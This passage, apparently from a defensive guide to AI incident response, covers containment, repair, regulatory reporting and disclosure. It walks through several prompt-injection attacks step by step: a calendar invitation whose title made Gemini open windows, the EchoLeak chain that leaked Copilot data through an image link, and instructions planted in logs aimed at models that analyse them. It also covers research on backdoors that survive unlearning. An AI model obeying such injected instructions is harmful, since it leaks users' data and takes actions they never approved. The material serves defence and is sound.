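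Segal also points out that an employee who ran a fake interview test has a personal reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to the job search. He has no information that this happened at Binance. Investigators can lose weeks of logs when an employee delays reporting, and a company can reduce this risk with little effort by promising in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

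### Using AI to analyse the evidence

An incident involving an AI assistant can leave investigators with tens of thousands of conversations, far more than a small team can read. CoSAI suggests using AI to gather the facts for a first assessment and to summarise evidence. The AI Safety Institute proposes, only as a concept, an "AI as an Incident Judge" that would infer the causes of an incident and decide how to limit its effects. A summary that a person can check is much safer than an automatic decision about cause, especially since the judge would have the same kinds of weakness as the system under investigation.

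The greatest danger is that the evidence contains instructions aimed at the model analysing it. After a successful prompt injection, the logs will include instructions that one model has already followed. An attacker who expects an investigation could add a sentence telling any model that reads the log to describe the session as routine, or to include a link in its summary. Opening the link could send details of the case from the analyst's machine to the attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers may exploit agents that write or analyse incident reports to disclose confidential information or hide something in the report.

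CoSAI recommends using an isolated environment to run AI tools that analyse evidence. The model should receive a read-only copy of the evidence and have no internet access, no memory shared with other cases and no tools that can change anything. A model from a different provider is less likely to follow the same injected instructions, but the team must check that it may lawfully send customers' conversations to that provider. Clearly marking the evidence as data also helps, though the model may still follow instructions inside it.

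An isolated model cannot leak information or damage evidence, but it could still write a false summary. The team can make errors easier to find by requiring the model to give an exact quotation and a record number for every finding. An ordinary program can then confirm that each quotation appears in the cited record, and an investigator can read it in context. Processing each conversation separately prevents an instruction in one from affecting how the model treats the others.

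Relevant conversations that the model misses are harder to notice than findings it invents. To check for them, the team can mix in old conversations it knows to be malicious and count how many the model finds. It should also read a random sample of the conversations that the model dismissed. If the model dismisses 2,000 conversations and an investigator reads 100 of them at random and finds nothing relevant, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 60 relevant conversations remain among the 2,000. That may be good enough for estimating how many customers received a false promise. If a single missed conversation could contain the attacker's original instruction, someone should also run an ordinary text search on all 2,000 for the names, addresses and phrases already found elsewhere in the case.

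## Containing an attack on an AI system and restoring service

A response team usually has to contain an attack on an AI system before it knows the cause. It can stop the whole system, or disable one part and keep the rest running. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the team have a graduated plan for each AI system and practise it in advance. The paper particularly recommends being able to withdraw an agent's access to one outside service within minutes, without redeploying the whole application.

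For the call centre assistant that promised free returns, a graduated plan might look like this.

| Step | What it stops | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the refund tool | Wrongful refunds, but not false promises | Immediate refunds |
| Pass questions about returns to staff | False promises about returns | Fast answers on that subject |
| Switch to an older copy of the documents | Planted entries, if the copy predates them | Recent information |
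| Have staff approve every answer | Most false answers, if staff notice them | Fast answers on every subject |
| Stop the assistant | Everything the assistant does, but not what an attacker does with tokens copied from it | The whole service |

The smallest step is the best choice only if it is likely to work. Suppose stopping the assistant costs $2,000 an hour in extra staff, passing only the returns questions to staff costs $300, and each hour of false promises costs $5,000. If the team needs an hour to see whether the smaller step has worked, it should try that step only if it is at least 66% confident of success. At 66%, the expected cost of the smaller step is $300 + 0.34 × $5,000 = $2,000, the same as stopping the assistant. If the system could injure someone or do something irreversible, the team should stop all of it first and restore parts later.

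The control that stops the AI system also has to work during an attack. The AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface that has higher privileges than the AI system and that an anomaly in the system cannot affect.

### Containment for each type of system

CoSAI groups its short-term containment measures by the design of the system.

| Design | CoSAI's measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
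| Plain chatbot | Check inputs more strictly, lower the temperature, filter content | Attackers can reword their text |
| Chatbot with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation histories | Destroys evidence and useful notes |
| Chatbot with a retrieval store | Quarantine the suspect source, check what the search returns | Another source may contain the same false text |
| Agent with tools | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, remove unneeded permissions | Does not undo what the agent has already done |

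Lowering the temperature can make an attack worse. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so it avoids an error that has only a 10% probability. But if a planted document has raised the probability of the word "free" to 60%, every customer gets the false answer.

For a system with memory, CoSAI's sample playbook is better than its general advice to reset. The playbook first suspends access to the poisoned part of the memory and isolates the session. Analysts then receive a copy of the memory and compare the suspect notes with earlier harmless ones before anyone deletes a note.

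The team needs that copy to investigate the attack and to test the repair. A poisoned note may identify the web page it came from, which lets the team find other users whose assistants read the same page. If the team erases the only copy and the assistant then behaves well, nobody can tell whether the repair worked or the attack stopped only because the note was gone.

In another of CoSAI's playbooks, the response to prompt injection depends on how the injected text reached the agent. If the text came in a user's message, the playbook calls for suspending that session for a person to review. If it came from a retrieved document, the playbook calls for filtering or removing the content. If it was in the agent's own configuration, the playbook calls for taking the agent offline, which makes sense because the configuration affects every user.

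An agent that searches documents and uses tools needs both sets of measures. Disabling the tools first is usually best, because a company can correct a false answer more easily than it can recover a payment.

### Stolen tokens and the Salesloft Drift breach

Disabling an agent's tools does not stop an attacker who has copied its OAuth tokens, which let one online service act in another without a password. In August 2025, attackers used such tokens to steal data from customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records.

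SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack* reports that the attackers had access to the code repositories of Salesloft, Drift's owner, between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and copied its customers' tokens. Because Salesloft held the tokens, a breach of its cloud also exposed its customers' Salesforce accounts. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app in Salesforce.

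From 8 to 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from those accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and other credentials. Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. None of these reports describes any manipulation of the model, so filtering prompts or restoring an earlier model would not have helped.

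On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. They had to revoke both kinds because an attacker can use a valid refresh token to obtain new access tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. At that point, Salesloft believed customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe.

On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attack was wider than first thought. The attackers had also used tokens from Drift's e-mail integration to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the integration. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. The e-mail tokens may have stayed valid for eight days after the first revocation, so a team handling a similar attack should revoke every credential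 the system holds at the start, even if it has seen the attacker use only one connection.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline. The attackers explored its Salesforce account for several days, then exported the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August. They deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. It learned of the breach only on 23 August. No response team could have stopped a three-minute export by hand, so automatic limits on bulk exports would have helped more than a faster response.

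Cloudflare disabled Drift's account, revoked its credentials and removed all Salesloft software. It also disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce and reconnected them one at a time with new credentials, which it now changes weekly. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support messages, so Cloudflare searched the stolen text for them. It found 104 of its own access tokens, which revoking Drift's credentials would not have protected. It replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

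Salesforce restored its connection with Salesloft on 7 September. In its public account, Salesloft did not explain how the attackers got into its repositories or why it kept the tokens in that cloud environment, according to CyberScoop. In March 2026, Salesloft announced, without mentioning the breach, that it would gradually retire Drift in favour of another company's sales agents.

### Choosing a repair

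When the fault is in the AI system itself, the repair depends on which part the attacker changed. The times below are rough estimates for a company with one AI assistant and a few thousand documents.

| Repair | Cost | Speed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs | Low, but blocks some harmless text | Minutes to hours | High, because attackers can reword |
| Remove documents and rebuild the index | Little computing, more staff time | Hours to days | Moderate, from missed copies and contaminated memory |
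| Return to an earlier model | Low if the version is still available | Minutes to hours | Low for recent tampering, high if the poisoning is older |
| Retrain | High for a whole model, moderate for a small adaptation | Days to months | Low if the new data is clean |
| Attempt unlearning | Moderate, and needs specialists and the model's parameters | Days | Uncertain, because unknown backdoors may survive |

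Filtering mainly gives the response team time to make a better repair. The best classifier in Liu's tests on AgentDojo caught 82% of injections. If an attacker sent ten different versions of an attack and each had an independent 18% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 86% of the time. The true figure could be lower because versions of one attack are not independent, but an attacker who sees which versions fail can improve the next ones.

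Rebuilding a search index is cheap. A store of 5,000 documents of 40 kB each contains roughly 50 million tokens, so indexing it again costs $5 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens. Most of the work is deciding which documents to trust. The team should also clear cached search results, or the assistant may continue to read documents that the team has removed.

Restoring an earlier model helps only if it predates the tampering. If the team can establish when the bad data entered, it should choose a version from before that date rather than the newest one that seems to work normally. An older model may also be more vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection than the one it replaces.

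A company that adapted a model with its own examples can realistically retrain it by removing the poisoned examples and repeating the adaptation. Normally, only the developer can retrain the underlying model. A few poisoned examples may still be left in the training data, because tracing tools like the one Shan and colleagues tested do not find them all.

### Do backdoors survive unlearning?

To make a model unlearn a backdoor, a response team trains it further until it stops responding to the trigger. This works well when the team knows the trigger, but teams often don't. Researchers have therefore studied whether removing a known backdoor also removes others.

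*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with a two-step method for removing backdoors. The researchers first trained an agent to give a harmless response to a trigger of their own, hoping to displace the attacker's backdoor. This step erased about 56% of the original backdoors. They then made the agent unlearn their trigger, which removed almost all the remaining backdoors.

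The first step was less effective when the agent had several backdoors (up to four), erasing only about 36% of them. Across these groups, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others, or 87%. At that rate, if an attacker planted four backdoors and the team found and removed one, at least one of the other three would remain about 35% of the time, assuming the chances of removing each are independent.

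Some backdoors are much harder to remove this way. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), removing one backdoor from a Llama model often weakened others, including some with a different type of trigger. But the triggers "alice" and "bob" still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other types. The researchers suggest that removing one backdoor weakens another when both require similar changes to the model. A response team cannot check for this similarity if it has not found the other backdoor.

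Unlearning can also damage the model's ordinary abilities. *BackFlush* (2026) describes two versions of a method that removes older backdoors by training the model on new data and then making it unlearn that data. Both versions removed the backdoors effectively, but only one kept the model as useful as before.

In all three studies, the researchers could measure success because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A response team does not know which backdoors an attacker planted, so it cannot check a repair in the same way. Unlearning is a reasonable temporary repair for a model that only drafts text for a person to check. For a model that controls equipment, returning to a version from before the poisoning or retraining on checked data is much safer.

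### The calendar invitation that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* how an attack on an AI assistant can reach household devices. They targeted Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed the victim's e-mail address, and the victim's calendar had to accept the attacker's invitations.

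The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the victim asked Gemini about the week's events, its calendar agent read the title and passed it to the main model, which can call other agents. The instructions told the main model to wait until the victim said something like "thanks". When the victim did, the main model had the Google Home agent open a window, switch on the boiler or turn on the lights.

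Google had already tried to prevent one agent from launching another. Only the main model could launch agents, and each agent's working text was private. The attack got around these restrictions because the calendar agent still had to pass its output to the main model.

The researchers listed 14 attack scenarios, including deleting appointments, revealing the victim's location, stealing e-mail subjects and starting a video call. They took one scenario from an earlier researcher's demonstration and inferred another, an e-mail worm, from the e-mail theft. They rated ten as high to critical risks, based partly on how much skill and equipment an attacker needs. They did not measure how often each attack succeeds.

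Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google added several defences before they published in August. Users must now confirm sensitive actions in Gemini, including control of devices. Google also improved its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. It tested the defences against the original attacks and many variations and reported that they worked, but gave no success rates. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded them on video.

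The researchers estimated that their own, somewhat different set of safeguards would lower every risk to medium or less. They based this estimate on scoring too, without repeating the attacks. Asking users to confirm actions is probably the most valuable of Google's defences, if it happens rarely. Users of Anthropic's programming assistant approved 93% of the risky actions that needed their confirmation, and someone who approves everything would probably approve opening the window too.

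Suppose this happens in an office where the assistant controls the windows and heating. The responder could proceed in this order:

1. **Cut the assistant's access to the devices.** The responder does this in the settings of the device account and revokes the assistant's token. If someone only closed the window, the assistant could open it again. An overheating boiler is an exception, and whoever is nearest should switch it off first.
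2. **Return the devices to manual control.** Staff close the windows and set the heating by hand or in the manufacturer's app. They also delete any schedule the assistant created, because it may continue to run after the assistant loses access.
3. **Copy the evidence.** This includes the invitation, the conversation, the assistant's saved notes and the devices' records. The responder opens the calendar directly, because asking the assistant to list the events would load the instructions again, and thanking it could trigger them.
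4. **Clear the stored context.** The responder deletes the invitation from every calendar that received it, ends open conversations and removes any notes that came from it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) explains that the instructions can become active again whenever the user asks about events, so clearing the conversation alone is not enough. Deleting only the invitation would leave its text in any conversation already open.
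5. **Test the repair.** The team sends the saved invitation to a separate account with simulated devices. It also tries other wording, other trigger words, and instructions in e-mail subjects and the names of shared files.
6. **Reconnect the devices in stages.** The assistant might first only read the temperature, then control the lights, and later the heating. The office may decide that only a person should ever open the windows.

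The office can also restrict its calendars to known senders, but that would not stop an attack from a colleague or from an account that an attacker has taken over.

### When to return to service

CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, having testers look for new attacks and restoring service in phases, but it sets no numerical thresholds. A team has to choose its own thresholds before testing begins, or it may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. The following criteria might suit the office assistant.

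| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated attack tests | No unauthorised device command in 300 runs of the saved attack, or in 300 runs spread over 30 reworded versions |
| Normal-use tests | At least 190 of 200 ordinary tasks completed, compared with 194 before the repair |
| Closer monitoring | For two weeks, a person reviews every device command given after the assistant has read outside text |
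| Rule for stopping again | After one confirmed unauthorised command, the analyst on duty disconnects the devices; after a second, the whole assistant stops |

Normal-use tests are necessary because a fix can affect more than the attack. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a new filter, instruction or model can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. For example, a stricter filter might stop the attack on the office but also block every invitation to a meeting about security.

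The rule for shutting the restored service down again should depend on confirmed events, because a classifier's false alarms would otherwise stop the service almost immediately. The analyst should be able to apply the rule without asking anyone, since managers who have just approved the restoration may be reluctant to reverse it.

A system can pass these tests and still have the flaw. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts would go undetected in 300 test runs 74% of the time. An attacker who then sent 1,000 invitations would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

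A repaired filter may still miss attacks that nobody thought to test. For example, if engineers adjust a filter until it catches 30 reworded versions of an attack, it may not catch other versions. The team can reduce this risk by keeping some attack texts from the engineers until the final test, but the team still cannot test for a trigger it does not know about. A provider's next update may also undo the repair, so the team should repeat the tests after every update.

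A good result therefore justifies reconnecting tools, such as the lights, whose misuse the office would notice and could reverse. It is much weaker evidence that the assistant can safely be allowed to open a ground-floor window at night.

### Services that cannot stop

Some organisations cannot keep an AI system switched off until it passes such tests, because people depend on the service. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), points out that security researchers often assume a transparent model and a controlled test environment. But operators of power grids and hospitals have to run continuously, with few opportunities for testing and models that a vendor controls. The review recommends limiting each AI system's permissions from the start, requiring human approval for important actions, and preparing a way to return to an earlier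 state.

In one hypothetical example, an electricity company's AI assistant searches manuals, maintenance records and notes on the layout of the grid. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation. An operator short of time accepts it.

To withdraw that assistant safely, the control room needs a manual procedure that does not depend on the same documents. Switching to another provider's model would not help if the new model also searched the corrupted source. Engineers also have to check every setting that staff changed on the assistant's advice. Thapa and colleagues warn that other tools may already have reused the assistant's wrong information, so the errors could continue after it is offline.

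A manual mode also needs enough people. Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank 600 scans a day so that doctors see the most urgent first. Without it, the doctors have to look through the scans themselves and can finish only 450 a day. After four days, 600 scans would be waiting, possibly including urgent ones. If the hospital can postpone 200 routine scans a day, doctors can handle the remaining 400. Senior doctors need to decide in advance which scans can wait and for how long.

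The hospital can test whether 450 is realistic by working without the model for a few hours every month, which also keeps the staff in practice. If it has never done this, withdrawing the model immediately may be more dangerous than keeping it for a few hours under tight restrictions. The team could disconnect the model from outside data and have a doctor briefly check every scan it ranks as routine until enough staff arrive to take over.

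## Reporting incidents, disclosing vulnerabilities and sharing intelligence

While a hospital works without its AI model, its response team also has to tell people outside the hospital about the attack. Authorities need enough detail to judge whether other organisations are in danger and whether anyone broke the law. The supplier needs a technical description so it can fix the flaw. Other hospitals need to know what to look for in their own systems. One message rarely suits all these readers. A legal notice may never reach the supplier's engineers, and a detailed public warning could reveal an unfixed flaw to attackers.

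### What manufacturers must report in the EU

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in the hardware and software they sell in the EU, and severe incidents affecting the security of those products. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A severe incident could be an attacker taking over the server that sends updates to a company's cameras.

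The *Frequently Asked Questions* page of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirms that the duty covers products already on sale, including old cameras. Manufacturers need not report exploitation that they knew about before 11 September. A researcher's demonstration does not trigger the duty either. When Nassi and colleagues used Google's Gemini to open a window, they used only their own accounts, so Google would have had nothing to report under this rule.

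Suppose a camera maker receives reliable evidence at 09:00 on Monday 9 November that attackers are using a flaw in its cameras, and it releases a fix on 30 November.

| Deadline | What the camera maker files |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 November, 09:00 | An early warning, within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Thursday 12 November, 09:00 | A notification with general information and an initial assessment, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
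| Monday 14 December | A final report, within 14 days of the fix |

ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives a different final deadline for severe incidents, one month after the 72-hour notification. If the attacker had taken over the update server, the camera maker would have to submit its final report by 12 December, even if it had not finished the repair.

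The 14-day deadline for the final report on an exploited vulnerability starts only when a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. A maker that has abandoned a camera and offers no workaround may therefore never face that deadline, although its customers are the worst off. The rule also works poorly for AI flaws. A maker might add a filter, which counts as a mitigating measure, within a day and file its final report two weeks later while reworded attacks still get through.

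ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, interprets the act as allowing fines only from 11 December 2027. The duty to report already applies, but until then authorities may have few ways to punish late reports.

### How a notice reaches the national teams

Manufacturers file notices through the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA runs. An employee logs in with a personal account and a second factor, chooses a national CSIRT and fills in a form. That CSIRT and ENISA normally receive the notice at the same time. The CSIRT then forwards it to the teams in other EU countries where the product is available, and passes some of the information to the authorities that can investigate manufacturers.

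The manufacturer is responsible for choosing the right CSIRT, usually the one in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. Many camera makers have no office in the EU, so they have to work down a list, starting with the country where an authorised representative acts for most of their products, then considering importers, distributors and finally users. If the manufacturer chooses wrongly, the notice may be invalid, in which case it has to file again. It should therefore identify the right CSIRT before an attack, when it has more than 24 hours to do so.

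In exceptional circumstances, the CSIRT that first receives a notice may delay passing it on, for instance because sharing details of an unfixed flaw would put more users at risk. The manufacturer can indicate such grounds in its 72-hour notification, and ENISA then receives only part of the information until the CSIRT releases the rest. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the grounds must relate to cybersecurity, so fear of bad publicity would not be enough.

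Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, points out that the first version of the platform has no programming interface, so someone has to type every notice into a web form, in English. The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports, so a hospital that discovers a flaw has to contact its national CSIRT directly. If it is down, ENISA tells manufacturers to wait and file later, though they may call their CSIRT in the meantime.

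Only the employee who wrote a draft can see it on the platform, so a colleague who takes over from the night shift may have to start again. The platform's counter can also show the wrong deadline, because it adds 48 hours to the time of the early warning instead of 72 hours to the time the company became aware. If the camera maker sends its warning at 15:00 on Monday, the counter will show the notification as due at 15:00 on Wednesday, 18 hours before the legal deadline of 09:00 on Thursday. If it sends the warning late, at 15:00 on Tuesday, the counter will show 15:00 on Thursday, six hours after the legal deadline.

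ENISA plans to correct the counter. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, presents the two limits as the same, but they coincide only when a manufacturer takes the full 24 hours to send its warning. Companies should calculate the deadline themselves.

ENISA's guidance gives no figures for early use of the platform, and the agency has until September 2028 to produce its first trend report. Until then, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether manufacturers are filing on time or whether the notices help other countries' teams.

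### One incident, several deadlines

Organisations other than the camera maker also have a duty to report. Chatzitheodorou explains in *Four clocks, one incident* that a single incident can start separate deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS2 directive, data protection law and medical device rules.

NIS2 applies to organisations that run essential or important services, such as hospitals, power companies and cloud providers. They must report significant incidents, which are those that cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable harm to others. They must warn their national CSIRT or another authority within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and send a final report within a month of that notification. The exact procedure depends on national law.

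| EU rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | An exploited vulnerability or severe incident affecting a product | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| NIS2 | Operator of an essential or important service | A significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisation responsible for the personal data | A breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours |
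| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days |
| AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developer of the model | Serious harm or a serious security breach | 2 to 15 days |

If attackers exploited a flaw in a hospital's cameras and copied pictures of patients, the camera maker would report the flaw and the hospital would report the data breach. The hospital would also report under NIS2 if the attack seriously disrupted its work. Their deadlines would differ because the two organisations would probably learn of the attack at different times.

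Chatzitheodorou warns that authorities may judge every later statement against the first notice. This matters especially for AI systems, where the first explanation is often wrong. A team that writes "an attacker poisoned the documents" on the first day may have to retract it a week later. It is safer to write that the assistant gave false answers and that the team found an unexplained edit but has not yet established the cause.

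### What the AI Act requires after the 2026 amendments

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). According to Jones Walker (2025), providers have between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity and the type of harm. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a template for these reports.

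The amendments of July 2026 make it hard to say whom Article 73 binds today. Article 73 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amended *Article 113* postpones the rules that define those systems, along with most of the requirements for them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the changes, lists the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products.

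A provider could argue that it therefore has nothing to report before December 2027. An authority could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 73 too if they had meant to. A provider whose system clearly belongs in a high-risk category would do well to prepare as if the duty applied. For AI in machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the reporting duties into the machinery rules, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

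The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the act's term for the most capable ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of these models have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters, to the EU's AI Office. They must then update the office every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

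For most other AI systems, a compromise that causes no serious harm falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out. For example, the call centre assistant that promised free returns was probably not a high-risk system, nobody was hurt, and no personal data leaked. The company might not have to report the attack to anyone unless it belongs to a sector covered by NIS2 and the losses were severe.

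### Reporting in the United States

The United States has no single reporting platform like the EU's. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The deadlines apply only once CISA's final rule takes effect, and in 2025 the agency moved its target date to May 2026. Response teams in critical sectors should check the rule's status before an incident.

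A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every US state also has a law on notifying people whose personal data has leaked. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the largest AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. Theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the law doesn't cover some thefts that a developer in the EU would have to report within five days.

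The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which organisations in critical sectors would exchange information about attacks on AI. Most existing centres serve a single sector, but hospitals, banks and power companies may all rent the same model, so a centre for AI could spot a pattern across sectors that none of the others would see. The plan gave no date or budget for the centre.

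Such a centre would also need companies to share threat information with it. The federal law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they do so lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025. Company lawyers are likely to advise against sharing whenever that protection is in doubt.

### What to write about a compromised agent

None of these deadlines specify what a useful report on a compromised agent should contain. The most detailed proposal is a list by Pustozerova and colleagues. Two of the authors edited the paper and collected input from 23 experts, apparently the other authors, who work at universities and at companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm. Each expert wrote about their own field and did not necessarily endorse the rest. The paper describes no survey, vote or trial of the list on a real incident, so the list shows what informed people consider important, but its usefulness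 in practice is still unproven.

Teams should already be logging many of the proposed fields. The list adds the agent's effects on the operating system, the boundaries between trusted and untrusted components, and the protocols agents use to pass tasks to each other. It also includes both the planned and the actual arrangement of agents, because an agent may call on others that nobody expected it to use.

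Pustozerova and colleagues include the authentication tokens an agent used. A report should identify a token without reproducing it, because anyone who reads a working token could log in with it, as the attackers did with Drift's tokens.

They also distinguish the evidence a team should keep from the information it should disclose, but don't specify how to separate the two. For the production-planning agent that started a warehouse line at night, a team might divide the information like this.

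| Information | Kept by the team | Sent to the authority | Shared with other defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and documents | Full text | The hidden instruction and the harmful call | The instruction, without names or order numbers |
| Tools | Every call, with its arguments | Tools available and tools used | The type of tool the attacker misused |
| Delegation | Accounts and names | Roles, and whether anyone approved the start | That one approval covered many actions |
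| Tokens | Identifier, permissions and time of use | Permissions, and when the team revoked them | The service that other companies should check |

### When the report itself is a risk

A report on an agent collects sensitive material in one place, and Pustozerova and colleagues describe several ways to abuse such reports. An attacker who knows the reporting form can design an attack that none of its fields would record. An attacker could also compromise a rival's agent solely to trigger a mandatory report that might reveal how the agent works. Someone inside the company could hide confidential data in a long report to get it past the controls that normally stop it from leaving the company.

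Publishing only totals reduces these risks but does not remove them. Suppose an authority publishes the number of incidents in a category once it has five reports, and a competitor files four fake reports about agents in pharmaceutical warehouses. If the category then appears, the competitor knows that at least one other company reported an incident. The authority could prevent this by counting only reports from companies whose identity it has checked. ENISA's platform lets a new representative file up to 20 notices before that check becomes mandatory. This is sensible for urgent warnings, but unchecked notices are a poor basis for statistics.

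Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with broad categories, so that many reports share the same description. This protects companies but can hide the detail that makes a report useful. For example, "Agent misused a tool" could describe both the warehouse line incident and the theft of a customer list. The best solution is probably to use different levels of detail for public statistics, technical investigators and courts.

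Fear of exposure also leads organisations to report too little. Pustozerova and colleagues point to aviation, where EU rules cover both mandatory and voluntary reports and require that the people who file them be treated fairly and their identities removed. AI companies lack the airlines' long tradition of such reporting, but the example shows that the law can require reports without punishing the people who file them.

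### Getting a flaw in an AI system fixed

In coordinated disclosure, a finder, a vendor and often a response team fix a vulnerability before publishing it. The finder writes privately to the vendor's PSIRT, which confirms the flaw and prepares a fix. They then publish the flaw on an agreed date, usually with a CVE number, a public identifier for that flaw. ENISA can assign these numbers. Once a reported flaw is public, ENISA also adds it to the EU's own vulnerability database if the manufacturer agrees. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes this database as the first with official support to cover the whole EU.

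If the vendor does not answer or the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which grew out of the first response team, has done this work for decades and normally publishes flaws after 45 days, with or without a fix. In 2024 it published lessons from its first cases involving AI and machine learning. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, but disclosure still has problems with ownership, flaws that many models share, and fixes that nobody outside the vendor can verify.

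The first obstacle to reporting a vulnerability is that the finder may not know who is responsible for it. If an airline's chatbot reveals other passengers' bookings, the fault could be in the model, the airline's instructions, the retrieval store or a connector from another company. The finder should report it to the company that operates the chatbot, because that company has contracts with all the others. If the same attack works on the model on its own, the finder should also report it to the model's developer.

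Flaws that affect many products are harder to keep secret. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center warned of two techniques that made chatbots ignore their safety rules, and it listed eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When a flaw affects many ordinary software products, it usually comes from a shared component, and one corrected version of that component can fix them all. These chatbots had no common code to correct, so every developer needed its own defence, and the first to publish would have exposed the rest. It is also hard to know which other systems such a flaw affects. Pustozerova and colleagues list whether a vulnerability in one agent extends to others among the open research problems.

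A fix is difficult to verify because a failed replay of the attack proves little, and the vendor may have blocked only the finder's exact text. The finder can hold back a few reworded versions to test once the vendor declares the flaw fixed. If the service is hosted, however, the vendor's usage limits may prevent the hundreds of attempts that a reliable test needs.

### EchoLeak, from discovery to fix

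EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's e-mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security, an Israeli company, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack combined several weaknesses:

1. The attacker sent an e-mail with instructions worded as if for the person receiving it, which got them past Microsoft's classifier for injected text.
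2. When that person later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the e-mail along with confidential material.
3. The instructions made the model write an image link with some of that material in the address, in a format that Copilot's link filter missed.
4. The browser loaded the image automatically. The request went through a Microsoft service that the browser's security rules allowed, and from there to the attacker.

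The victim did not have to open the e-mail or click on anything. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune that Microsoft first attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers, and the two companies publicly disclosed the flaw in June. Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers and that customers did not need to do anything.

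Five months is a long time for a serious flaw in a service that the vendor runs itself. Microsoft controlled the assistant, the mail system and the filters, so ownership was unusually clear. Gruss attributed part of the delay to finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new type of attack to them. Someone reporting a flaw in a system with parts from four companies could expect to wait longer.

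The image link in this case was an ordinary software flaw, and an engineer can close that route and confirm that it stays closed. The model's tendency to follow instructions in an e-mail is much harder to remove. It therefore makes sense for a vendor to first close the route by which data leaves, because an injected instruction does much less damage if the model cannot send anything out. Customers could not check which of the two problems Microsoft had fixed, or how thoroughly.

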